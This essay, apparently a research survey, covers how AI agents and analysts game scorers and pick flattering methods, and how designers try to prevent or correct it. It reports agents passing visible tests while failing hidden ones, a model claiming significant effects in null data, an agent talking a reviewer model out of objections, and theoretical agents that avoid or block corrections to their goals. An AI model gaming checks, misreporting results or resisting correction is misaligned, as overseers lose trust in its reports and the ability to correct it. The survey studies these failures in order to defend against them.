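Cheating this blatant was rare. A more typical case was a database whose commands all worked separately but failed in combination. It passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between the two scores "reward hacking", while acknowledging that such failures aren't deliberate. The term seems too strong, because the hidden tests are also harder. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if they were simply less able to write complex programs.

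The cause may not matter much to someone relying on the visible score. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Showing the agents more tests had mixed results. When the researchers added combined commands to the visible tests, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, it rose by 25 points.

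Hidden tests can catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. In almost all the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected. The standard suite had checked only that valid programs ran correctly. If SpecBench's designers had also left out invalid programs, the compiler would have passed nearly all the hidden tests.

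### Hiding the official score

In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the official score out of a much larger search. Their system at Amazon runs more than a thousand AI agents at once to write GPU kernels for a public NVIDIA benchmark. On 11 November 2026, it ranked first on three of the benchmark's public leaderboards.

The agents choose between kernels using timings from the team's own GPUs and never see an official score. Programs outside the model check whether each kernel gives correct results. They also rerun most new best kernels on input sizes and extreme values that the benchmark doesn't use.

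The official timings confirmed most of the gains. The final kernels ran 5.30 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline by the team's timings, and 4.47 times as fast when the researchers used official timings for the three public boards. The team's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed than NVIDIA's, which inflated the team's figures, so the difference isn't good evidence of overfitting.

The official results still somewhat influenced the search. People used the public standings to decide which kernels to submit, and from late October they also moved computing power towards problems where the team was just behind first place. The agents learned only how many of them could work on a problem at once. An agent can infer far less from that limit than from a score, but designers who want full separation would also have to hide the results from the people running the search.

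Separation also didn't protect the system from mistakes in the scorer. For a time, the scorer accepted kernels as correct after running them on too few test cases. When the team found the fault, they downgraded the affected kernels, which lowered the best results on some problems.

### When a second model makes the same mistakes

Many systems use a second AI model as the scorer. This helps most if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of flawed analyses. If their errors are independent, 4% of flawed analyses get past both. If the second reviewer misses 60% of the flawed analyses that the first one misses, 12% get past both, and if they always miss the same ones, 20% do.

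Models trained on similar data may well share blind spots. In Gunsilius and colleagues' fast-food study, for example, both AI reviewers passed nearly all the analyses even though the agents' choice of measures was biased. Reviewers who see only the finished analysis can't detect this kind of selection, so a third such reviewer would not have helped.

A model may also favour its own output. Researchers have found that this preference remains after they account for quality, and that it extends to output from other models in the same family. The cause is unclear. The model may favour familiar text, or it may write in the style that it rates highly. If a designer uses one copy of a model to write solutions and another to judge them, both copies will have the same preferences.

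Models are also weak judges of research plans, which matters if the scorer has to approve an inference method before anyone knows the result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Its 92 pairs include only comparisons in which the human judges felt strongly about their choice. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the human preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher.

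Tossing a coin 92 times gives a score with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard deviations better than guessing.

A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that, by their estimate, the humans spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model wrote very little and couldn't search the web. More effort might improve the models' scores. The human preferences also aren't ground truth for which proposals are better, so a model could disagree with them and be right.

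*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a judgement closer to the choice of inference method. It asked 12 leading models whether the methods in 1,099 real research proposals were sound, and compared their answers with labels based on reviewers' comments. The models showed a persistent bias towards optimism. If all the available judges lean towards approval, a vote among them won't correct it.

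The system can also try to persuade the judge. L3M uses a reviewer model with no tools, which must approve risky commands before the agent runs them. In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed Claude Opus 5's commands and initially objected to about a third of them. When the agent defended its command, the reviewer withdrew its objection about nine times in ten. The published figures don't show whether the reviewer's first objections were usually mistaken or it was easy to persuade.

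One of L3M's design patterns limits how much a piece of text can influence an agent. A fresh model with no permissions reads the text and can reply only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Hidden instructions in the text can then affect only which of the three words the model returns. This protects well against an instruction to delete files, but it is much less useful for a scorer, because a single "yes" may be all the system needs.

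### Criteria and measurements from outside

If another party controls the criteria, the system can't redefine success. Qu and colleagues' kernels had to satisfy both the team's rules and NVIDIA's, and each set caught things the other missed.

On one problem, the fastest kernel by local timing ran at 14.55 times the speed of the baseline. NVIDIA's site rejected three submissions in a row because they took more than five minutes to build. The kernels contained dozens of variants and timed them during use to pick the fastest. The team packed another such kernel into fewer files, and the site accepted it. But the team had decided that choosing variants this way was a reward hack, so it replaced the kernel with one that didn't time variants during use.

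Programmers often let software time several variants and keep the fastest, so whether this counts as cheating depends on the rules. On another problem, the search spent about a third of the run building on kernels that did the same thing before the team banned it. The ban cut the speed from 25.36 to 23.88 times the baseline, and the search soon made up the loss. An agent that controlled the criteria would have had a reason not to impose the ban.

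The official tests also missed a serious fault in an early kernel for one problem. The kernel ran at 5.73 times the baseline speed, but the team's extra checks showed that it gave inaccurate results on some other input sizes. Fixing it reduced the speed to 4.17 times the baseline. The search continued from the corrected version and eventually reached 15.20 times, so in this case the stricter scorer didn't prevent a fast result.

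An outside party is useful only if it doesn't share the system's stake in the result. The seed merchant could hire a laboratory to grow the maize, measure it and run the sign test. The laboratory would be a separate scorer, but it would be using the test the merchant chose, and it might hope that he'd hire it again.

Measurements of the outside world are the hardest for an agent to sway with argument. Writing a better report can't make a kernel run faster on NVIDIA's GPUs. But a measurement covers only the conditions tested, as the kernel with the inaccurate results shows.

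AI data analysts rarely have anything comparable. Nobody can look up the true effect of immigration on support for the welfare state and use it to grade an agent's estimate. Researchers can grade an agent on null data or on data with a planted effect, but an agent that does well on those tests could still pick a flattering method for the real survey, where the scorer has no true answer to check against.

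## Can a system be built so that a flattering method gains it nothing?

Hidden tests and sealed-off scorers make it harder for a system to get a flattering result, but the system still has something to gain from one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) doubt that such barriers will hold indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most of them. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, they look for designs that give the agent no reason to try.

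Several such designs are possible in theory. An agent can learn its goal through a process that its actions can't steer. It can judge any change to its beliefs using the beliefs it already holds. Or its designers can reward it only for accuracy. Each design removes the gain from a flattering method under conditions that are hard to meet.

### A goal the agent can't steer

The child who asks a parent whether to become a banker (reward 10) or a doctor (reward 1) can rig the answer if the parents disagree and the child knows what each will say. Armstrong and colleagues define this precisely. Let h be the complete history of what the agent does and observes, and π its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. A reward-learning process gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h). The average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, is:

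e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R, summed over every R

The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy π, and riggable otherwise. Similarly, by conservation of expected evidence, the expected value of a Bayesian's future beliefs equals their current beliefs when their method is fixed.

To be uninfluenceable, a process must meet a stricter condition. Let μ be a possible world, such as the one where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Each world must come with its own fixed probabilities for the reward functions, P(R | μ), so that all the agent can do is work out which world it is in:

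P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over every μ

When each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable but fails this stricter test, because no fixed link between worlds and goals can produce it. If the mother says "banker", the child becomes a banker for certain, so every world where she says "banker" must be a banker world. Likewise, every world where the father says "doctor" must be a doctor world. The world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" would then have to be both a banker world and a doctor world, which is impossible.

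### Needless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 12 squares. Money lies one step north of the agent's starting square, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, it gives each career a probability of 50%.

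The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. They compared an ordinary agent, which adopts the first answer it receives, with an agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say.

| What the parents will say | Ordinary agent's estimate of its reward | Ordinary agent's true reward | Reward of the agent that follows the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
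| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a coin toss | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but the agent doesn't know which | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows that its mother will say "banker". It still takes a detour to hear her say it, at a penalty of 0.4, because only a spoken answer changes its goal.

In the second case, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", which would leave it with a goal worth at most 1. So it asks neither parent, keeps its 50% chance of being a banker and takes the money, which it values at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. An AI analyst would be doing much the same if it skipped the one check likely to overturn its result.

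In the third case, it asks the father because he is closer. When the parents disagree, it ends up on the wrong square with −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45.

These figures follow from the rules of a tiny world, so they illustrate the theory but don't measure how often real agents behave this way.

Rigging can also make an agent give up reward. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because that earns 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father earns 1. But asking her is the worse choice by both standards, since it scores 9 instead of 10 by the banker's and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's. The child accepts that loss to determine which standard applies. A research agent might similarly run a wasteful pilot study because the pilot will lead to an easier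 metric.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. The agent's choice of plan can't shift the average standard, so a plan that beats another by every possible standard also beats it on average. They also prove a partial converse, that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabeled, without changing its structure, so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. This doesn't mean that every riggable process wastes reward as it stands.

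### Winning by losing at chess

An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards without swapping the colours. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that makes the swap earns its reward by losing, which is far easier than winning.

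Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. But the matching process may involve strange goals. For the child whose parents toss coins, the matching process's goal in the world where both say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. Designers who want an agent to learn what they meant therefore need the original process to be uninfluenceable.

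### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues offer a repair that works for any reward-learning process. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change what was written, so the process is uninfluenceable. If it is told to maximise the function that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own note. The repair is to tell it to maximise the function that would have been there in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but it can't learn from that note what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

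In general, the designers pick a default policy, π₀, and each world's goal is the one that the original process would have reached under that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h), summed over every h

In the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother. For a research agent, the default policy might be a plain script that picks a metric. The agent would have to use the metric the script would have picked, so it would gain nothing by tampering with the pilot data.

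The repair depends heavily on the default. If the designers had made walking to the father the default, his answer would have been the correct one. A seed merchant who wanted a certain result could choose the default that leads to it, and the agent would follow that default.

Designers have to settle much else in advance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if a process consists of "asking a parent", somebody has to define both "asking" and "parent". They also warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. This is awkward because designers often discover that a goal is wrong only by watching the agent pursue it.

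Everitt and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the agent treats the user's true wishes as a hidden fact and learns about them by Bayes' rule. The designers have to specify how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible wish, including feedback that the agent has tampered with, because the agent never observes the true wishes and so can't learn these probabilities from data. If the designers get them wrong, the agent may treat a genuine correction as uninformative. An agent that learns a counterfactual goal may also ignore a correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. The incentive to gather information may also be strong enough that either kind of agent uses unpleasant means, such as interrogating the user.

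*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) tests related ideas on examples where people's preferences change. In one, Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he became a poet, he would hate being one. If the assistant serves the preferences Derek would have had without it, its best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one.

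The assistant gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he wanted. So the example doesn't refute the envelope repair, which guarantees only that the agent can't gain by changing its goal. But it shows that an agent with no reason to rig its goal can still influence people in ways they would regret. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Under some of the cautious objectives, the only acceptable policy was often to do nothing.

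### Rewards based on beliefs

Even an agent with the right goal may be able to fool itself about whether it has reached that goal. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for each diamond its camera shows in a goal area. The agent can earn reward by taping pictures of diamonds to the lens. In 2012 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on what the agent believes instead of what it observes. An agent with an accurate predictive model knows about the tape, so it still believes the goal area is empty and gets no reward.

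The agent might then try to change its predictive model. If it could adopt a model that wrongly classifies the pictures as diamonds, it would still get its reward. This would be a form of biased selection.

To prevent this, the agent can judge every plan by its current model. Suppose the pump program's reward is its confidence that the pump is sound, minus 0.3 for any repair. It starts out 50% confident, and a repair is sure to work. The program can also switch, with no penalty, to a model that rates every pump as sound.

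| Plan | Value by the model it would have afterwards | Value by its current model |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repair the pump | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Switch to the flattering model | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The current model forecasts that switching would leave the pump as it was, so a program that evaluates plans with its current model will repair the pump.

### When the designers want to correct the model

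Sometimes the current model is wrong and the designers want to replace it. How the agent responds depends on whether it plans for its own later decisions.

Suppose the program mistakenly uses method B, which assumes that the sensor is wired in reverse, and the designers are about to install method A. The sensor shows 1. Under B, the pump has only a 20% chance of being sound, so the best plan is a repair, worth 0.7. After the switch to A, the program will calculate an 80% chance and skip the repair, which B values at only 0.2. A program that anticipates this while still using B will calculate that the correction loses 0.5, and so has a reason to block it.

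A program that plans as if it will always use B predicts that it will make the repair whether or not the designers install A. It therefore calculates no loss from the correction and has no reason to resist it.

Everitt and colleagues reach the same two conclusions more generally, using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how an agent's actions affect its reward. An agent that plans for its later changes may have a reason to protect its present predictive model, while an agent that ignores them has no reason to influence the model. If no chain of arrows runs from an action through the later model to the reward, the agent can't gain by changing the model. The first conclusion is only a possibility because the diagrams can rule out a motive but can't prove that one exists.

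Their examples show the same split when the reward function needs correcting. An agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function gives it credit for rocks, and a visit to the user would fix the mistake. An agent that plans for later changes to its reward function avoids the user and collects rocks, while one that ignores those changes doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

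An agent that ignores later changes won't protect its model from accidents, and it may act inconsistently, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and then having to clear them out again. The choice of training algorithm may also unintentionally determine whether an agent ignores later changes or plans for them. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning, a standard method, may naturally produce agents that ignore them, while some versions of a similar method called SARSA may produce agents that plan for them.

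For the second agent to have no motive, several conditions must hold:

- The reward function stays fixed while the model changes.
- The model is private, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- The agent doesn't plan to use its later models as evidence about the world.

The privacy condition could easily fail for an AI analyst. If reviewers can inspect the analyst's model and trust some models more than others, the analyst may gain by changing its model to please them.

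The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence that the pump is sound as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses only the first number would then start to reward broken pumps. Even if the model stays the same, an agent could look for beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

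The rule also does not make the current model accurate. If the program's model predicts that a coat of paint repairs a pump, the program will paint the pump and collect its reward. If training has already produced a model biased towards "sound", the program will keep using it. The rule only removes a reason to corrupt a good model, so designers still need to train the model on something other than the reward, such as its success at predicting observations. Everitt and colleagues left it to later work to turn these principles into practical algorithms and test them.

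### Paying for accuracy

In all these designs, the agent still has preferences about the state of the world. Designers can avoid this by making the reward depend only on how accurate the agent's beliefs are. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it actually believes.

The squared-error penalty used earlier on the pump program, also known as the Brier score, is one example. If an event has probability p and the forecaster reports q, the expected penalty is:

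p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q = p. Not every sensible-looking formula works this way. Suppose a forecaster instead earned q if the event happened and 1 − q if it didn't. The table compares the two rules for a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%:

| Report | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) | Expected payment under the other rule (higher is better) |
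|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The second rule pays forecasters to exaggerate, though it too gives more credit for being confidently right than for being confidently wrong.

Language models are usually trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which doesn't penalize wild guesses. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also had the model state its confidence, and subtracted the Brier score of that confidence from the reward. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability of being correct.

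The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit, so a model could earn more by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0.

On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points after ordinary training and 3 points after the new training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. The improvement carried over only partly to kinds of question the model hadn't trained on, where the gap was 46 points after ordinary training and 21 after the new training.

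Small changes to a reward can undo its guarantee. If the bonus for a correct answer is the model's stated confidence instead of a fixed 1, a model with a 60% chance of being correct would do best by claiming 90%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards whose bonus varies with confidence and demonstrates what it calls confidence reward hacking on practical datasets.

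A proper scoring rule also doesn't stop a system from choosing convenient questions. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.24 on a question it is 60% sure about and only 0.01 on one it is 99% sure about, so it will pick easy questions if it can.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't affect what it predicts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy. Investors might then lose confidence and make the prediction come true.

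Suppose a company's chance of bankruptcy is 20% if the system forecasts 0%, and rises steadily to 80% if it forecasts 100%. The only accurate forecast is 50%, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are each off by 20 percentage points, but their expected penalty is only 0.20 because they make the outcome easier to predict. The system therefore scores better with an inaccurate forecast, and it has no reason to prefer 0% to 100%, even though forecasting 0% makes bankruptcy much less likely.

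One remedy is a counterfactual oracle. After someone submits a question, a coin toss determines whether people read the answer. The system gets no reward if they do, and otherwise its reward depends on whether the answer turns out to be right. The system therefore gains nothing from any effect its answer has on the world. The drawback is that some answers must go unread, and somebody must later find out whether they were correct.

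Changing the scoring rule helps only in some cases. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that if there are two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, a suitable rule can make the best-scoring report as close to accurate as desired. With more than two outcomes, no rule can guarantee this. In the paper's simulations, the error was often more than 5 to 10%.

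Other researchers have looked for ways around the problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) sets several predictors against each other in a zero-sum contest, so a predictor that made the outcome easier to predict would help a rival as well. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) develops new scoring methods, but they rely on assumptions that may be hard to justify in practice.

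All this matters more for systems that forecast markets or elections than for an analyst of old survey data, whose report can't change how people answered.

### When nobody learns the truth

With the analyst of old survey data, however, nobody knows the true answer, so nobody can score its estimate. Peer prediction, a method for such cases, rewards each participant according to how well its answer helps predict other participants' answers.

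Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, both before and after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is:

log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer)

Suppose the first participant says "yes", which the expert had thought 50% likely. The second participant scores 0.47 if its answer raises that probability to 80%, and −0.92 if its answer lowers it to 20%. The expert earns its own reward under the logarithmic scoring rule, so it has a reason to report honest probabilities.

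If everyone starts with the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues extend an approximate version of this result to participants with different priors, if there are enough of them. With four possible answers and moderate disagreement between priors (both of the theorem's measures of variation set to 1), limiting the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% probability requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts.

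In practice, peer prediction seems to work with far fewer models. Qiu and colleagues used four copies of a model with 8 billion parameters to train a model that malicious fine-tuning had made less truthful. The training recovered most of the lost truthfulness, though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

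The method rewards honest reports of what participants believe, but those beliefs may be wrong. GPT-6-Luna, which reported a significant effect in nearly every dataset with no effects, would score almost nothing for the bare claim that an effect exists, because a claim that never varies doesn't help predict anything. But if several copies of Luna saw the same data and all chose to report the same outcome that looked significant by chance, each report would help predict the others. All the copies would then score well for the same false finding.

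Dishonest participants could also coordinate. If they all swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would predict each other just as well as before. The theorem allows for this because it guarantees only that honesty earns at least as much reward as any other equilibrium.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that has no stake in the effects of its answers. Its training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset. Nobody rewards it or chooses between versions of it based on what happens after people use its predictions. It can still forecast those effects, but the forecasts don't feed back into its training.

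The dataset separates facts from claims. For example, it would record as a fact that a certain paper reports a negative effect of immigration. Whether the effect exists would be a hypothesis, to which the predictor assigns a probability. This is meant to stop the predictor from simply repeating what people say.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues sort possible predictors into bands by how far they are from the posterior, and prove that:

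P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. As an illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small but don't measure them for a real system. They also give requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but no algorithm.

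The argument that R is small applies to harms that require many coordinated errors, which a random predictor is unlikely to make. A single flattering estimate requires only one error, so protection against ordinary biased selection comes from the training rule, which gives the predictor no incentive to favor one conclusion over another.

The predictor's answers are also honest only relative to its prior and data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could engineer either one to produce a posterior that steers people towards harm, and that their theorems don't prevent this. They also allow for agents that use the predictor as a component. Such an agent could have interests of its own and ask the predictor only questions whose honest answers suit those interests.

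## Can biased selection be measured and corrected afterwards?

All the mechanisms so far act before the system reaches its conclusion, by restricting its choices or access, or by changing its incentives. Another approach is to let the system choose its method freely, measure how much the choice depended on the result, and adjust the result to compensate. This suits researchers who want an agent to explore, because an agent limited to preplanned tests can't follow up unexpected findings.

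Statisticians call this problem selective inference, and they worked on it long before AI analysts existed. According to *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), worries about using the same data to choose a question and to answer it date back to the 1940s.

### Splitting the data

The simplest correction is to split the data in two. The agent explores one half without restriction and chooses an analysis, which someone then runs once on the other half. If the halves are independent, the p-value from the second half is valid however the agent chose the analysis, so nobody has to understand the agent or believe its account of what it did. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) describes the selection step as "completely unconstrained".

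The drawback is the loss of data. If a test fixed in advance would detect a real effect 80% of the time on the full data, the same test on half the data would detect it about 51% of the time. The agent also has less data to explore, so it is more likely to pick the wrong outcome to test.

*On Selecting and Conditioning* also shows that splitting is generally inadmissible, meaning that some other method with the same error guarantee finds everything that splitting finds and sometimes more. This is partly because splitting ignores the evidence that remains in the first half of the data after the agent has used it to choose. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, recovers some of this kind of evidence from 92 psychology studies that other researchers had repeated. The repeat studies alone gave 34 significant findings. Combining them with the originals, after correcting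 the originals for publication bias, gave 47.

### The selection multiplier

Sood corrects a p-value for selection by comparing it with other p-values that have gone through the same selection. Suppose a journal publishes only results with p-values below 0.05. If there is no effect, the published p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so 60% of them are 0.03 or lower. A published p-value of 0.03 should therefore be corrected to 0.03/0.05 = 0.6.

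That calculation requires knowing the journal's rule. Nobody can write down an AI agent's rule for choosing analyses, but researchers can rerun the agent and see what it chooses. Gunsilius and colleagues use these reruns to estimate a selection multiplier, λ. It is how often the agent picks an analysis when that analysis's p-value is at least as small as the reported one, divided by how often the agent picks that analysis overall.

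The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the p-value that an analysis gives on a random dataset with no effect, u the p-value the agent reported, and S the event that the agent selects that analysis. The corrected p-value is the chance of a result this small among the datasets on which the agent selects the analysis:

P(p ≤ u | S) = P(p ≤ u) × P(S | p ≤ u) / P(S)

For a fixed, exactly valid test, P(p ≤ u) is just u, and the remaining fraction is the multiplier. So:

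corrected p-value = u × λ

For example, a reported p-value of 0.03 with a multiplier of 2.42 becomes 0.073, which is no longer significant.

The formula gives the same false positive rate as the earlier calculation for the minimum wage agent that tests whichever group, teenagers or adults, has the larger gap in employment. If the minimum wage has no effect, the agent picks teenagers half the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when their p-value is 0.05 or lower. The multiplier is therefore 0.975 / 0.5 = 1.95, and the false positive rate is 0.05 × 1.95 = 0.0975.

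An agent whose choice doesn't depend on the result has a multiplier of 1. At the other extreme, if an agent picks an analysis only when its p-value is at least as small as the reported p-value u, the multiplier is 1/u and the corrected p-value is 1.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues estimate the multiplier as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full data, reports a p-value and saves the code for its chosen analysis.
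2. The researchers draw random subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each one.
3. They sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is no higher than the reported one, and the rest.
4. They give some subsamples of each kind to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt.
5. Each copy chooses an analysis and describes it. It then sees the original description and judges whether the two match.

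If the copies match the original in a share a₁ of the favourable subsamples and a₀ of the others, the multiplier is:

λ = a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

The overall selection rate, on the bottom line, weights the favourable subsamples by u because a favourable result should occur with probability u when there is no effect.

The subsamples have to look like ordinary datasets. The bootstrap, a standard resampling method, can include the same person twice, and an agent might notice the duplicates and change its analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore never repeat a person within a subsample. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data and spent time trying to explain the mismatch, so the researchers edited the documentation for each replay.

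### Tests of the correction

The first test replaced the AI agent with a simple program that chose the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. When there are no real effects, that rule produces false positives 22% of the time. The correction reduced the rate to 4.2% with 100 replays on each kind of subsample, and to 6.0% with 1,000.

The harder test gave GPT-6-Luna the same request for a compelling finding that had led it to report significant effects in almost every dataset that had no real effect. Because the number of replays was limited, a corrected result counted as significant only if the upper end of its confidence range was below 0.05.

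| Data | Replays per dataset | Significant as reported | Significant after correction | Significant with a test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 240 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 5% expected |
| Simulated trials, no effect | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% expected |
| Real experiments, scrambled or invented treatment | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% expected |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 240 | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
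| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 240 | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The 5.1% rate is far below 98%, though the exact rates are uncertain. It comes from 5 of 99 datasets, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. In another 19 of the 99, no replay chose the original analysis, so the researchers couldn't estimate a correction and counted the result as not significant. The method therefore avoids some false positives by producing no estimate.

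The correction also misses many real effects. It found the smaller effect about half the time, roughly as often as a test fixed in advance would on half the data. An agent that explored the other half would find it somewhat less often, because it would sometimes choose an outcome that the programme hadn't changed. So on these data, the 240 extra agent runs probably gave only a modest gain over splitting.

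Gunsilius and colleagues prove that the correction works as datasets become very large, but the proof guarantees little for datasets of ordinary size. It shows that the probability of any event differs between the subsamples and fresh data by at most √(m/(2n) × ln(1/ρ)), where n is the size of the full dataset, m the size of a subsample and ρ the chance that the agent selects the analysis. If each subsample is a tenth of the data and the agent selects the analysis 1% of the time, the limit is 0.48. That is far too large to ensure an accurate estimate of a 1% selection rate, so the evidence for the method comes mostly from the simulations.

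### Immigration and the minimum wage

The researchers then applied the correction to two real questions. On immigration, Luna's lead finding was that a 10-point higher share of immigrants was associated with a 4.6-point drop in support for government help for the unemployed, on a 100-point scale. Luna had called its search a "breadth check", but it picked this analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was at least this significant as it did overall. The finding was still significant after the correction.

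The minimum wage data come from a 1992 survey of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and Pennsylvania, which hadn't. Luna's estimate was that the rise added the equivalent of 2.97 full-time employees per restaurant. The corrected p-value for this estimate was 0.043, but its confidence range went up to 0.052, so the result failed the stricter test.

| Agent | Question | Reported p-value | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
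|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | Immigration | 0.012 | 2.42 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Minimum wage | 0.025 | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | Minimum wage | 0.028 | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Minimum wage | 0.027 | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Minimum wage | 0.041 | 1.00 | 0.041 |

Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis in about 90% of replays, whether or not the result was favourable. Its reported p-value on the minimum wage was the weakest of the four, but its corrected p-value was the strongest.

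The multiplier depends on more than the number of analyses an agent tries. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna a menu of 108 regressions on immigration and told it which rule to use to choose among them. All three rules below led to the same analysis on the full data, with a p-value of 0.026.

| Rule | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Report an analysis named in advance | 1.00 | 0.026 |
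| Report the most negative of the 108 | 1.38 | 0.035 |
| Report the named analysis if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 14.31 | 0.366 |

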